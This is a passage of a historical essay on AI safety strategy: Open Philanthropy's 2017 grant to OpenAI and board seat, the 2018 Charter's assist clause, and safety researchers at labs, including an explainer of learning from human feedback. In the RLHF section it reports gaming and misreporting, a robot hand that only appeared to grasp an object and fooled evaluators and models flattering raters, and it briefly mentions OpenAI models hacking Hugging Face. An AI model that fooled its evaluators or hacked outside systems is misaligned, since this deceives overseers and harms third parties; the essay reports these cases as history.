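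In the comments, one reader asked for evidence that OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy's approval, since it had famous founders and could hire whomever it wanted. The same reader thought OpenAI might have welcomed Karnofsky for free but charged for the seat so that it could refuse other applicants more easily. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so $30 million could be a significant share of the money it could use.

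Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already followed the subject than about newcomers a year later. They would see that the largest funder of AI safety backed OpenAI and had not spoken out about its problems, and would conclude that the experts approved. He answered the point about pledges by arguing that if the money was too little to matter, OpenAI was receiving an endorsement, and if it was enough to matter, Open Philanthropy was substantially expanding an organisation that he thought increased the risk from AI.

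The tax filings support the second half of this dilemma, since the money clearly mattered to OpenAI in 2017. They weaken his argument that OpenAI must have wanted something other than cash, but he had also pointed out that a large grant signals endorsement, whatever OpenAI wanted. Open Philanthropy's staff shared this concern when they kept the first MIRI grant small, partly because a large one "might signal a stronger endorsement from us than was warranted". By October 2017 they were less concerned, because they had made more grants in the field and a single large one would stand out less. The OpenAI grant stood out a great deal, since by Hoffman's count it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

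Some effective altruists may have gone to work at OpenAI partly because of the endorsement, and defenders of the grant have since named this as the main downside they can see. How many did so is unknown, because nobody has separated them from those who would have gone anyway. Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, seems to have anticipated the problem. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

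### What would have happened without the grant

Years later, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana whose fortune Open Philanthropy was set up to give away, answered for the funder. He had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky.

Moskovitz thought critics imagined that OpenAI might never have started without the grant, a possibility he put at "effectively 0%". He was right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. Another possibility was that its original funders would have given more. When someone asked whether the grant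 had therefore done nothing to speed OpenAI up, he agreed and said he hoped it had slowed things down.

A critic replied that few people believed OpenAI owed its existence to the grant, but that it was more reasonable to worry that without it OpenAI would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors. The critic doubted that OpenAI would have made a concession like a board seat if it had easier ways to raise money. Moskovitz answered that young organisations routinely give major investors board seats, and that Altman's attitude had been closer to "would you like to join in on this?" than to a sale. This fits reasonably well with the 2017 account, in which Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership, so OpenAI does not seem to have offered the seat out of desperation.

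Another critic argued that extra money could change the odds of a breakthrough, and offered a simple model in which each $1 million spent on AI research has an independent 1% chance of producing an AI system impressive enough to attract a huge investment. The chance of at least one success after spending *n* million dollars is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With only the $30 million grant, OpenAI would have had a 26% chance. If it had $100 million from other sources, the grant would have raised its chance from about 63% to 73%. If it had a billion, the grant would have made almost no difference. The 1% was only for illustration, but the model shows that the grant's effect depended heavily on whether donors honored their pledges. Since the non-profit received about $103 million from other donors by the end of 2020, the middle case looks closest to the truth.

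The model assumes, however, that nobody would have replaced the missing money. A defender of the grant who had sat on the board of Vicarious objected that OpenAI only needed to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going until it had an AI model that could attract a billion dollars. In his experience, investors had kept funding a pure research lab because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress.

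The filings suggest that without the first two instalments, and with no replacement, OpenAI would have ended 2018 almost $18 million in the red. But in February 2018 it named several new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, and reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was significantly increasing his contribution (OpenAI 2018). Since Altman was also willing to lend it $10 million, OpenAI would most likely have found the money, perhaps after some months of slower growth or on slightly worse terms.

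The grant probably had little direct effect on OpenAI's speed, but Moskovitz's confidence that it had none is hard to justify. His evidence came largely from people with a stake in the answer, himself included. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because the grant may have delayed the commercial turn that critics dislike if a shortage of money would otherwise have pushed OpenAI to create its for-profit company a year earlier. The grant is one part of a larger dispute about whether the AI risk community's involvement sped up AI.

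### Karnofsky's years on the board

ProPublica's filings list Karnofsky as an unpaid director for every year from 2017 to 2021, so he kept the seat after the three years of payments ended. His vote carried the most weight early on. After Elon Musk left in February 2018, the board had four members: Karnofsky, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The other three were co-founders of OpenAI. By 2021 the board had more than doubled.

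Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI made some of its most important decisions, including publishing its Charter in 2018 and creating its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. How he voted, what he objected to and whether he got any proposal changed are not public.

Most of what is publicly known comes from people on the funder's side. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time and energy thinking about them. He wasn't sure what anyone could legally share, and said it is hard to establish what difference a single director makes. In the same discussion, someone recalled an Open Philanthropy staff member mentioning positive changes that a non-disclosure agreement kept her from describing. That account is second-hand and cannot be checked, so it is very weak evidence.

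Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time" and take part in its early decisions. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but said this was not the only consideration. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He did not name a decision that his presence on the board had changed.

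This silence is unsurprising, because directors owe a duty of confidentiality and people soon stop sharing private arguments with a director who reports them. The Partnership on AI had the same difficulty when it claimed to have influenced members it wouldn't name. But Open Philanthropy gave the benefits of its partnership with OpenAI as the main reason for spending $30 million, and confidentiality hides almost all the evidence of those benefits. The drawbacks are much easier to see because OpenAI's products and fundraising are public. The public record therefore probably makes the grant look somewhat worse than it was, though it isn't possible to tell by how much.

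Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and in more depth at the end of the three years. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading labs, and how far the two agreed on the main risks. It would renew the grant only if OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks, or if the partnership was tangibly helping it become one. Open Philanthropy promised to do these reviews but did not promise to publish them, although it expected to share more of its thinking. As of November 2025, the page announcing the grant included no follow-up review.

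The filings show that contributions to the non-profit fell to $2.7 million in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021, so Open Philanthropy cannot have renewed the grant on anything like the old scale. By then OpenAI was raising its money through the for-profit company, and a donation would have bought little influence. We therefore can't infer from the lack of a renewal whether Open Philanthropy was satisfied.

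Critics returned to the grant in 2024, after several public disputes over OpenAI's conduct. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had predictably put capabilities ahead of safety, because companies seldom turn down huge profits. Fowler concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should keep making decisions about AI safety. He complained, among other things, that the board seat had achieved little, and that the grant had let OpenAI present itself as safer than it was and had encouraged people to work there.

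Others found this much too strong. One reply to Fowler said that he would have to show that the grant was obviously bad at the time, and that his arguments came nowhere near doing so. Another commenter pointed out that something hard to influence can still be worth trying to influence. This commenter thought, without much confidence, that the grant had probably done more harm than good, but that it had still been a great idea given what people knew in 2017. Judging the decision separately from its outcome seems more sensible, though this verdict is a little too lenient on Open Philanthropy. People already knew in 2017 that money could influence a research lab, and Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant did not mention this.

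Wei Dai, another participant, thought Karnofsky should have asked his contacts at OpenAI whether the company made people sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise it. When someone raised the question with Karnofsky in 2022, he replied that he didn't know and that he had not signed one himself. He had left the board by then, but he had joined it to help oversee governance, and agreements that keep former staff quiet are a governance matter. His answer also suggests that his own reticence about OpenAI came from confidentiality rather than from a promise not to criticise.

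Karnofsky gave up the board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, a direct competitor. Their relationship was among the ties disclosed in 2017. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. One commenter in the 2024 discussion thought the real mistake came later, when the community failed to keep its place on the board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

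## The OpenAI Charter of 2018 and its promise to stop competing

Holden Karnofsky had been on OpenAI's board for about a year when the organisation published its Charter in April 2018, a one-page statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing AGI. The Charter includes the assist clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first. People trying to influence companies rather than governments could hardly have hoped for more, since no law required OpenAI to make this promise. The promise's value depended on who would decide when it applied, and the wording left that decision almost entirely to OpenAI.

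### Four principles and one promise

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. Under the heading "broadly distributed benefits", it promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the good of everyone and to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power. Under "technical leadership", it claimed it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Under "cooperative orientation", it promised to work with other institutions, though it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

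The assist clause belongs to the remaining principle, "long-term safety". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". People often call this the "merge-and-assist" clause, but OpenAI did not promise to merge with anyone.

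No other leading developer appears to have made a comparable public promise before 2023. Several had endorsed the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, but these contain no commitment to stand aside for a rival. OpenAI had therefore promised to help a rival that got ahead of it, without any rival promising to do the same. The promise gave rivals no reason to slow down, and OpenAI would never have to keep it as long as it stayed ahead.

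### Who would decide

OpenAI never defined "value-aligned". In 2017 Open Philanthropy had used almost the same words to describe OpenAI's leaders, whom it knew well. A company judging its competitors, by contrast, loses a great deal if it decides that one of them deserves the description. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and others wrote an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a planned restructuring of the company. They also urged the officials to ask whether OpenAI held that no other frontier company was aligned with its mission, and if so, why.

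Anthropic was the rival most likely to count as safety-conscious, but OpenAI would find it especially hard to help because the two companies get on badly. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blamed their deep split for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

OpenAI would also have to estimate the rival's chances, mostly without seeing its unreleased work. OpenAI said in the Charter that it expected to publish less over time because of safety and security concerns, and a rival with the same concerns would do likewise, making the estimate harder. Even with full access, there is no agreed way to tell whether a project has a 55% or a 35% chance of building AGI within two years.

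"Assisting" is just as vague, and could mean sharing safety research, lending computing power and staff, or handing over models. "Stop competing" is much less simple for a company with paying customers and large investors than it was for a non-profit lab with no products. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, Microsoft alone had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024, in return for a share of future profits. A rival would also have to accept the help, and an agreement between competitors to stop competing raises questions under antitrust law.

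OpenAI gave the Charter more legal weight than most companies give their principles. When it created its capped-profit company in 2019, it announced that investors and employees would sign agreements putting the obligation to the Charter first, even if this cost them their whole financial stake. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* reports that the company's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. An investor who sued OpenAI for keeping its promise to stop competing would therefore have had a weak case.

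The promise would have been hard to enforce. A rival had no contract to sue on. The non-profit's board could have ordered the company to stop competing, and the two attorneys general could act if the directors betrayed the charity's purpose. But that purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, and directors who sincerely believed that OpenAI would build it more safely than anyone else could argue that continuing served the purpose better than stopping. The attorneys general would have had a stronger case against directors who never considered whether to stop.

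The Charter's claim that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI made things worse, though it has a reasonable defence. An organisation that has fallen far behind can offer a leader little and has little influence over it, so OpenAI needed to be good at building AI for its assistance to matter. Hedley and colleagues read the Charter as a plan to compete hard while keeping competition subordinate to the mission. But staying at the front takes money and talented people, and investors and staff usually expect to win. Each year that OpenAI succeeded at technical leadership, the assist clause became harder to keep. Its success also added one more strong competitor to the race it feared.

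The promise also conflicted with the first principle. If the second-best developer gives its staff and computers to the best one, the leader's advantage grows, and so does the concentration of power that OpenAI had promised to avoid. The intended safeguard is the requirement that the leader be value-aligned, but OpenAI left that term undefined.

One defence of the vague wording is that the technology was about to change, so a precise trigger written in 2018 would probably not have suited the situation years later. A general promise could at least give staff and directors something to appeal to in an argument. The letter to the attorneys general quotes Altman saying in 2018 that OpenAI had made the Charter public "so the public would hold us accountable", but the public can do that only if it can tell when OpenAI has broken its promise.

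### Two companies and their estimates

Suppose two developers, A and B, have both adopted the assist clause word for word and intend to keep it. Each knows its own unreleased research but sees only the other's products. They make the following estimates.

| | Chance that A builds AGI within two years | Chance that B builds AGI within two years |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate | 60% | 35% |
| B's estimate | 30% | 55% |

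Company A estimates that company B has a less than 50% chance of building AGI within two years, so A keeps competing. B does the same with A. Neither has lied or broken a promise, yet both think that AGI will probably arrive within two years, which is the kind of late race the clause was meant to prevent.

Suppose A shows B some of its results, and B raises its estimate of A's chances from 30% to 52%. B still does not have to stop competing. A's results may show that AGI is easier than B had thought, which would raise B's own chances too, perhaps to 70%. The promise covers a project that comes close "before we do", and B would still expect to get there first. B can also point out that the 50% figure is only what a typical trigger "might be", or decide that A is not value-aligned after all.

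Even if the companies trusted each other completely, it would be unclear which one should stop. If each accepted the other's estimate of its own chances, A would have a 60% chance and B a 55% chance. Both would be over the threshold, so each would have to stop and assist the other. The sensible solution is for the company further behind to stop, but that choice would depend on a gap of five percentage points, which is far smaller than the likely error in either forecast.

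Under a stricter reading, a rival must have a better-than-even chance of being *first* to build AGI within two years. This avoids the deadlock, because only one project can be first and so at most one company can have a chance above 50%. But with three equally strong developers, none can have more than a one-in-three chance, even if everyone is certain that AGI will arrive within two years. On this reading the clause applies only when one company is clearly ahead, and not in a close race between several, where Bostrom expected developers to find it hardest to pause for safety.

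A trigger based on OpenAI's own behaviour would have been easier to apply. For instance, OpenAI could have promised to approach its rivals about cooperating as soon as it began shortening safety tests to keep up with them. It would still have had to judge its own conduct honestly, but without forecasting anything.

### The clause as reassurance, 2023 to 2025

In February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI cited the clause as part of the case for trusting it with a technology that it was now selling. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed the clause, the cap on its investors' returns and the non-profit's control of the company among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. It also wrote that coordination between AGI developers to slow down at critical moments would probably be important.

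Nate Soares of MIRI commented on a draft that Altman sent him, and later published his comments beside the final text in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought it was "really cool" that OpenAI had the clause. He was much less sure that OpenAI would live up to Altman's post as a whole, and wrote that actions, not words, are what ultimately matter.

Soares's comparison also shows that the wording changed. Altman's draft described the clause as being about assisting other organisations instead of racing them. The final version has OpenAI assisting them "to advance safety" and omits the draft's next sentence, which Soares withheld at Altman's request. Helping a rival with safety is a smaller promise than helping it to build AGI. The change has limited significance because the post only paraphrased the Charter, which OpenAI did not change, but Altman's paraphrase did make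 the company's most demanding promise sound easier to keep.

That spring Altman told an interviewer that one advantage of OpenAI's structure was that it let the company stop competing and assist someone else. After OpenAI proposed in late 2024 to end the non-profit's control, Hedley and colleagues listed the promise to stop competing in a table of safeguards at stake. They marked its future as "Unknown" because OpenAI had not said whether the new company would honour the Charter, and added that even if the company promised to, it could easily change its mind.

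The restructuring that went ahead in October 2025 was less drastic. It left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider the public interest as well as shareholders. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If a rival ever seemed to meet the condition, most of the people assessing it would also be responsible for OpenAI's commercial success.

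### Has a rival met the condition?

By 2026 some people thought the charter's condition for OpenAI to stop competing had been met. *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a blog post summarized on the aggregator daily.dev, argued that it technically had. The post cited Altman's forecasts, which by then put AGI roughly two years away, and public rankings that placed OpenAI's models behind those of Anthropic and Google.

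The argument is clever because OpenAI cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive's forecasts, but it doesn't quite work. Altman was predicting when AGI would arrive, whoever built it, whereas the clause requires a particular rival to have a better-than-even chance of building it. Rankings measure how well released models do on today's tests, so they are little guide to unreleased work, and a lead in them may last only weeks. The post also had to assume that Anthropic or Google was value-aligned, a judgment OpenAI had reserved for itself.

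The clause can no longer be treated as a promise about the distant future. In January 2025 Altman said that AGI would probably be developed during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, the two-year window in the Charter's example will open by January 2027. A company that took the clause seriously would have a procedure for assessing its rivals by now, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

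Interest in merge-and-assist clauses like the one OpenAI adopted in 2018 revived in July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* suggested, among other things, that individual labs have such clauses "and take them seriously".

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contained no promise to stop competing or to assist a rival. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) described the text as an update of the 2018 Charter and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Another press comparison, reposted by index.vn, called the new approach to competition a "180-degree shift".

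OpenAI had not deleted the clause when these reports appeared, though they could easily leave readers thinking it had. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later, on 24 June 2026, with the assist clause intact. Altman's post did not mention the Charter.

A change to OpenAI's mission statement, which is a separate document from the Charter, adds to the confusion. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the company's tax filings year by year and finds that OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence in its return for 2024 and dropped the word "safely". No version since 2016 included a promise to assist a rival, so the edit is not evidence of any change to the Charter's clause.

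The journalists were nevertheless right that something had changed. In June 2026 OpenAI published a public policy agenda that describes the company's work as guided by the five new principles (OpenAI, 2026). Most likely, OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website but no longer relies on it. Altman had promised in the April post to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain what had become of the assist clause.

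In the new text, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In one respect this suits the present situation better than the Charter did, because several companies could pause together without anyone having to identify a leader or certify its values. But Altman doesn't commit OpenAI to this cooperation, and the text gives no condition, even a vague one, that would trigger it.

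By the end of 2026 OpenAI had also moved away from the assumption on which the clause depended, that one project would reach AGI first and the others might do best to help it. In September, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman argued that no single lab should be allowed to accumulate outsized power, and that pacing AI development did not mean stopping it. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defended competition as a source of progress and choice and a protection against concentrated power. The company now wanted an industry in which "many companies can succeed", as quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, rather than a race with a sole winner.

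Instead of standing aside, OpenAI proposed that all developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass people, and that each show its safeguards are good enough before building more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reported that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which tracks how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Shared measurements like this would help solve the problem of A and B, who had no common way to judge how far along they were.

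OpenAI wanted common standards because pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September had hurt its competitive position. The assist clause would have required a much larger sacrifice, and only from OpenAI.

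## Safety researchers inside the companies, 2016 to 2022

The assist clause left OpenAI to judge when a rival deserved its help, and many other safety questions at the leading labs also depended on the judgement of the people who worked there. Joining a lab was one way to improve those judgements. From 2016, researchers who worried about catastrophic risk took jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, and parts of the AI risk community urged others to follow.

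### Why take a job at a lab

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, a few months after it started. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he joined because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety "in the context of AI research that's already being done".

The strength of this reason depends on what safety research is like. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), a blog post from the same month, reports Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve present problems and can be done like any other machine-learning research. If so, it is best done in a lab with good researchers and new systems to study. Amodei told Wiblin that he disagreed with people at places like MIRI who thought catastrophe was the default outcome, or that preventing it meant solving some incredibly hard maths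 problem. People who agreed with MIRI had much less to gain from a job at OpenAI.

Safety researchers inside a lab could also influence its priorities. A lab's leaders decide how many people and how much computing power go to safety, and they will probably listen more to a colleague whose research they respect than to a critic at a university. Some also hoped that one lab's habits would spread to the rest of the industry. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a later post, goes further and suggests that it might be good to make one's own lab more powerful, if it is likely to act responsibly with AGI and shift industry culture towards safety. But this reasoning can justify almost any work that helps the company.

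The remaining reason was that researchers on a lab's staff would hear early about the kind of final push Dafoe had imagined. This would help only if they still worked there and the people in charge listened to them.

### Who went, and who sent them

In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. The team mainly did technical work, but also thought about how to get AI organisations to cooperate with one another and with policymakers. Amodei was team lead for safety research by November, when he appeared on the TWIML podcast episode *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). He had come to OpenAI to work on safety, but later became its vice president of research and helped to run the research that made its systems more capable.

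Jan Leike came from the academic side of the community. He did a brief postdoc at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and was still an associate there when Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, interviewed him about his work on DeepMind's technical safety team. *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) describes him as leading one of three teams in DeepMind's technical AGI group, each working on a different aspect of making advanced AI safe. In 2021 he became head of alignment at OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours.

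Rohin Shah joined DeepMind as a safety researcher after a doctorate at Berkeley. Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at Oxford, went to OpenAI in 2018 to do policy research. Dafoe left his Oxford group for DeepMind in 2021 to work on long-term strategy and governance. By then, several of the people who had argued for influencing the labs worked at them.

80,000 Hours did more than any other organisation to turn this into a career path. In the subtitle of its Amodei interview, it promised to explain "how to train for a job developing AI at OpenAI or DeepMind". The standard route was a PhD in machine learning, though physicists and computer scientists could switch. Listeners could test whether they were suited to the work by trying to reimplement a model from a recent paper quickly. Leike advised taking hard courses in computer science and mathematics, publishing a paper before applying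 for a PhD, and finding a supervisor with plenty of time. A later episode, with Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, presented machine-learning engineering as another way in.

Nobody has counted how many people took these jobs because of the advice. The advice must also have helped train people who never worked on safety, since the skills are much the same. 80,000 Hours presented it as an advantage that people who decided against safety work would have excellent options elsewhere in machine learning.

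The two kinds of work can be hard to tell apart, as Danny Hernandez's career shows. He discussed his route to OpenAI with Koehler in another 80,000 Hours interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he was an early researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He helped show that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown tenfold a year from 2012 to 2017, and later turned to alignment. His measurements could help both people preparing for powerful AI and people deciding how much to spend on building it.

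### Teaching a machine by comparing video clips

The best-known result of this period came from a collaboration between the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was written by three researchers from each company, including Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that hands out the reward, and this is hard for goals that people recognise when they see them but can't define. If the rule is slightly wrong, the system may do very well by the rule and still not do what anyone wanted, which is a small version of the misalignment that Bostrom had warned about. The researchers therefore had the system learn the reward from people's choices. Three processes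 ran at the same time:

1. An agent, the part that learns to act, tried things out in a simulated environment. Instead of a hand-written reward, it received the reward that a separate neural network, the reward predictor, gave to each of its actions.
2. The program picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called it a tie, or said that the two weren't comparable. The program preferred pairs on which several versions of the predictor disagreed.
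3. The reward predictor learned from all the choices so far, and the agent went on learning from the updated rewards.

To learn from a choice, the predictor needs a way to connect its rewards to what people prefer. It adds up the rewards it gives to a clip, and this total, R, determines how likely a person is to prefer that clip to another:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The predictor changes only a little if the person chooses A. It changes much more if they choose B, because it then raises its rewards for what happened in B and lowers them for what happened in A. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, the researchers also assumed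 that they answer at random 10% of the time.

The method needed little human time, between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. The people comparing clips were mostly contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and spent three to five seconds on each pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each, and the system didn't learn to beat the first level of Qbert.

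The researchers then tried goals for which no reward existed. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward rule that took two hours to write by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, so the paper is better evidence that the method can work than that it works reliably. The method could also fail in two ways that matter for safety. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reported that if people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agent ended up in situations the predictor had never learned to judge. In Pong, it hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win. The other failure happened while people were still giving feedback, when a robot that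 was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be grasping the object, but the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth. It's much harder to imagine such a simple fix for a system that misleads people about something they don't understand.

The project was encouraging as an attempt to influence companies. Two competing labs published their safety work together, and DeepMind presented the collaboration as part of the same openness that had led it to co-found the Partnership on AI. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he hoped the two labs would work together more closely. Neither company gave up much by collaborating, though, since neither was selling a product that depended on this kind of robot training.

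### From backflips to a product

OpenAI then applied the method to language models, which learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) wrote better summaries after learning from human comparisons than a model with 12 billion that had only learned from examples. Evaluators tended to like longer summaries, so the models learned to make theirs as long as the rules allowed.

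*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the next step, InstructGPT. It started from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. GPT-3 was good at continuing a text but often didn't do what a user asked, so customers had to phrase their requests carefully to get a useful answer.

The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had made up themselves. GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings, much as the reward predictor had learned from clips in 2017. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using another 31,000 prompts, all typed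 into OpenAI's system by customers. OpenAI later put the human feedback at about 20,000 hours.

The main result was that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come only from the text provided. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, no less toxic when it didn't, and more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic answers. It did not significantly improve on two tests of bias.

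These comparisons measure what OpenAI's contractors preferred on requests from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time and were clearly not representative of the people the models would affect. InstructGPT also usually followed users' instructions, even when this could cause harm.

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid service. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time the company's alignment research had gone into its product. The researchers had tried to keep what they called the "alignment tax" low, meaning the performance a developer gives up to make a model do what people want. They reasoned that companies won't adopt a safety method that makes their models worse. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing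 power used to train GPT-3, and customers on average preferred the result.

This was the clearest success for the people who had taken jobs at the labs. An idea that began with a safety team of two was now part of how a leading company, OpenAI, made its products. But OpenAI adopted it because it made the product better, so its adoption is weak evidence of whether safety staff could have persuaded the company to accept something that made the product worse, slower or less profitable. Critics have since argued that the method also sped up the commercial race. Whether they are right depends on what would have happened without it.

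The team did not claim to have solved the original problem. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues wrote that learning from human feedback would probably not be enough for AGI. The method assumes that people can judge a model's work, but a more capable model might learn to tell them what they want to hear, much as the robot hand had fooled its human evaluators. OpenAI hoped to train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually models that would do alignment research themselves.

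### The founding of Anthropic

By the time InstructGPT came out, all three OpenAI researchers on the 2017 paper had left the company. Christiano went to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, including Tom Brown, the third researcher. The podcast page for the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) described Anthropic as a safety and research company that wanted to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI systems. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a form OpenAI's company adopted in 2025.

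In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that the group had left OpenAI because it disliked the company's deal with Microsoft or objected to selling AI, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said that the disagreement was about how to do these things, and that it is much more productive to leave with people you trust and pursue your own vision than to argue with someone else's. Press reports from 2021 had described a split over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

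The two versions are more similar than they look, because an argument about how to commercialise AI is partly an argument about OpenAI's direction once it had a commercial partner. Amodei's version suits the head of a company that has since taken large investments from Google and Amazon, but he was there, and his account is more specific about what the group did not object to.

Amodei's departure was a failure for the strategy inside OpenAI. As vice president of research, he had risen about as high as a safety researcher could hope to, and he concluded that he couldn't get the company to do things the way he thought necessary. A new recruit to the safety team was unlikely to do better. His departure also led Karnofsky to leave OpenAI's board, so the community lost influence on the board as well as among the staff.

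Safety work at OpenAI continued, however. Leike arrived from DeepMind to lead it, and InstructGPT followed within about a year. The InstructGPT paper described a well-behaved model as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", terms taken from a 2021 paper led by Amanda Askell, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI's research into what happens inside neural networks fared worse after the split. Anthropic made this research a priority, and in August 2022 OpenAI admitted that it was underinvesting in it.

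The original hope was that concerned researchers would make existing labs more careful. Instead, some of them started another lab, which spread their influence in a way that was not really part of the early strategy. The new lab could set an example for the others but also had to compete with them. Whether this was a good outcome depends mostly on how one weighs a more careful competitor against a more crowded race.

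### Did the job change the researcher?

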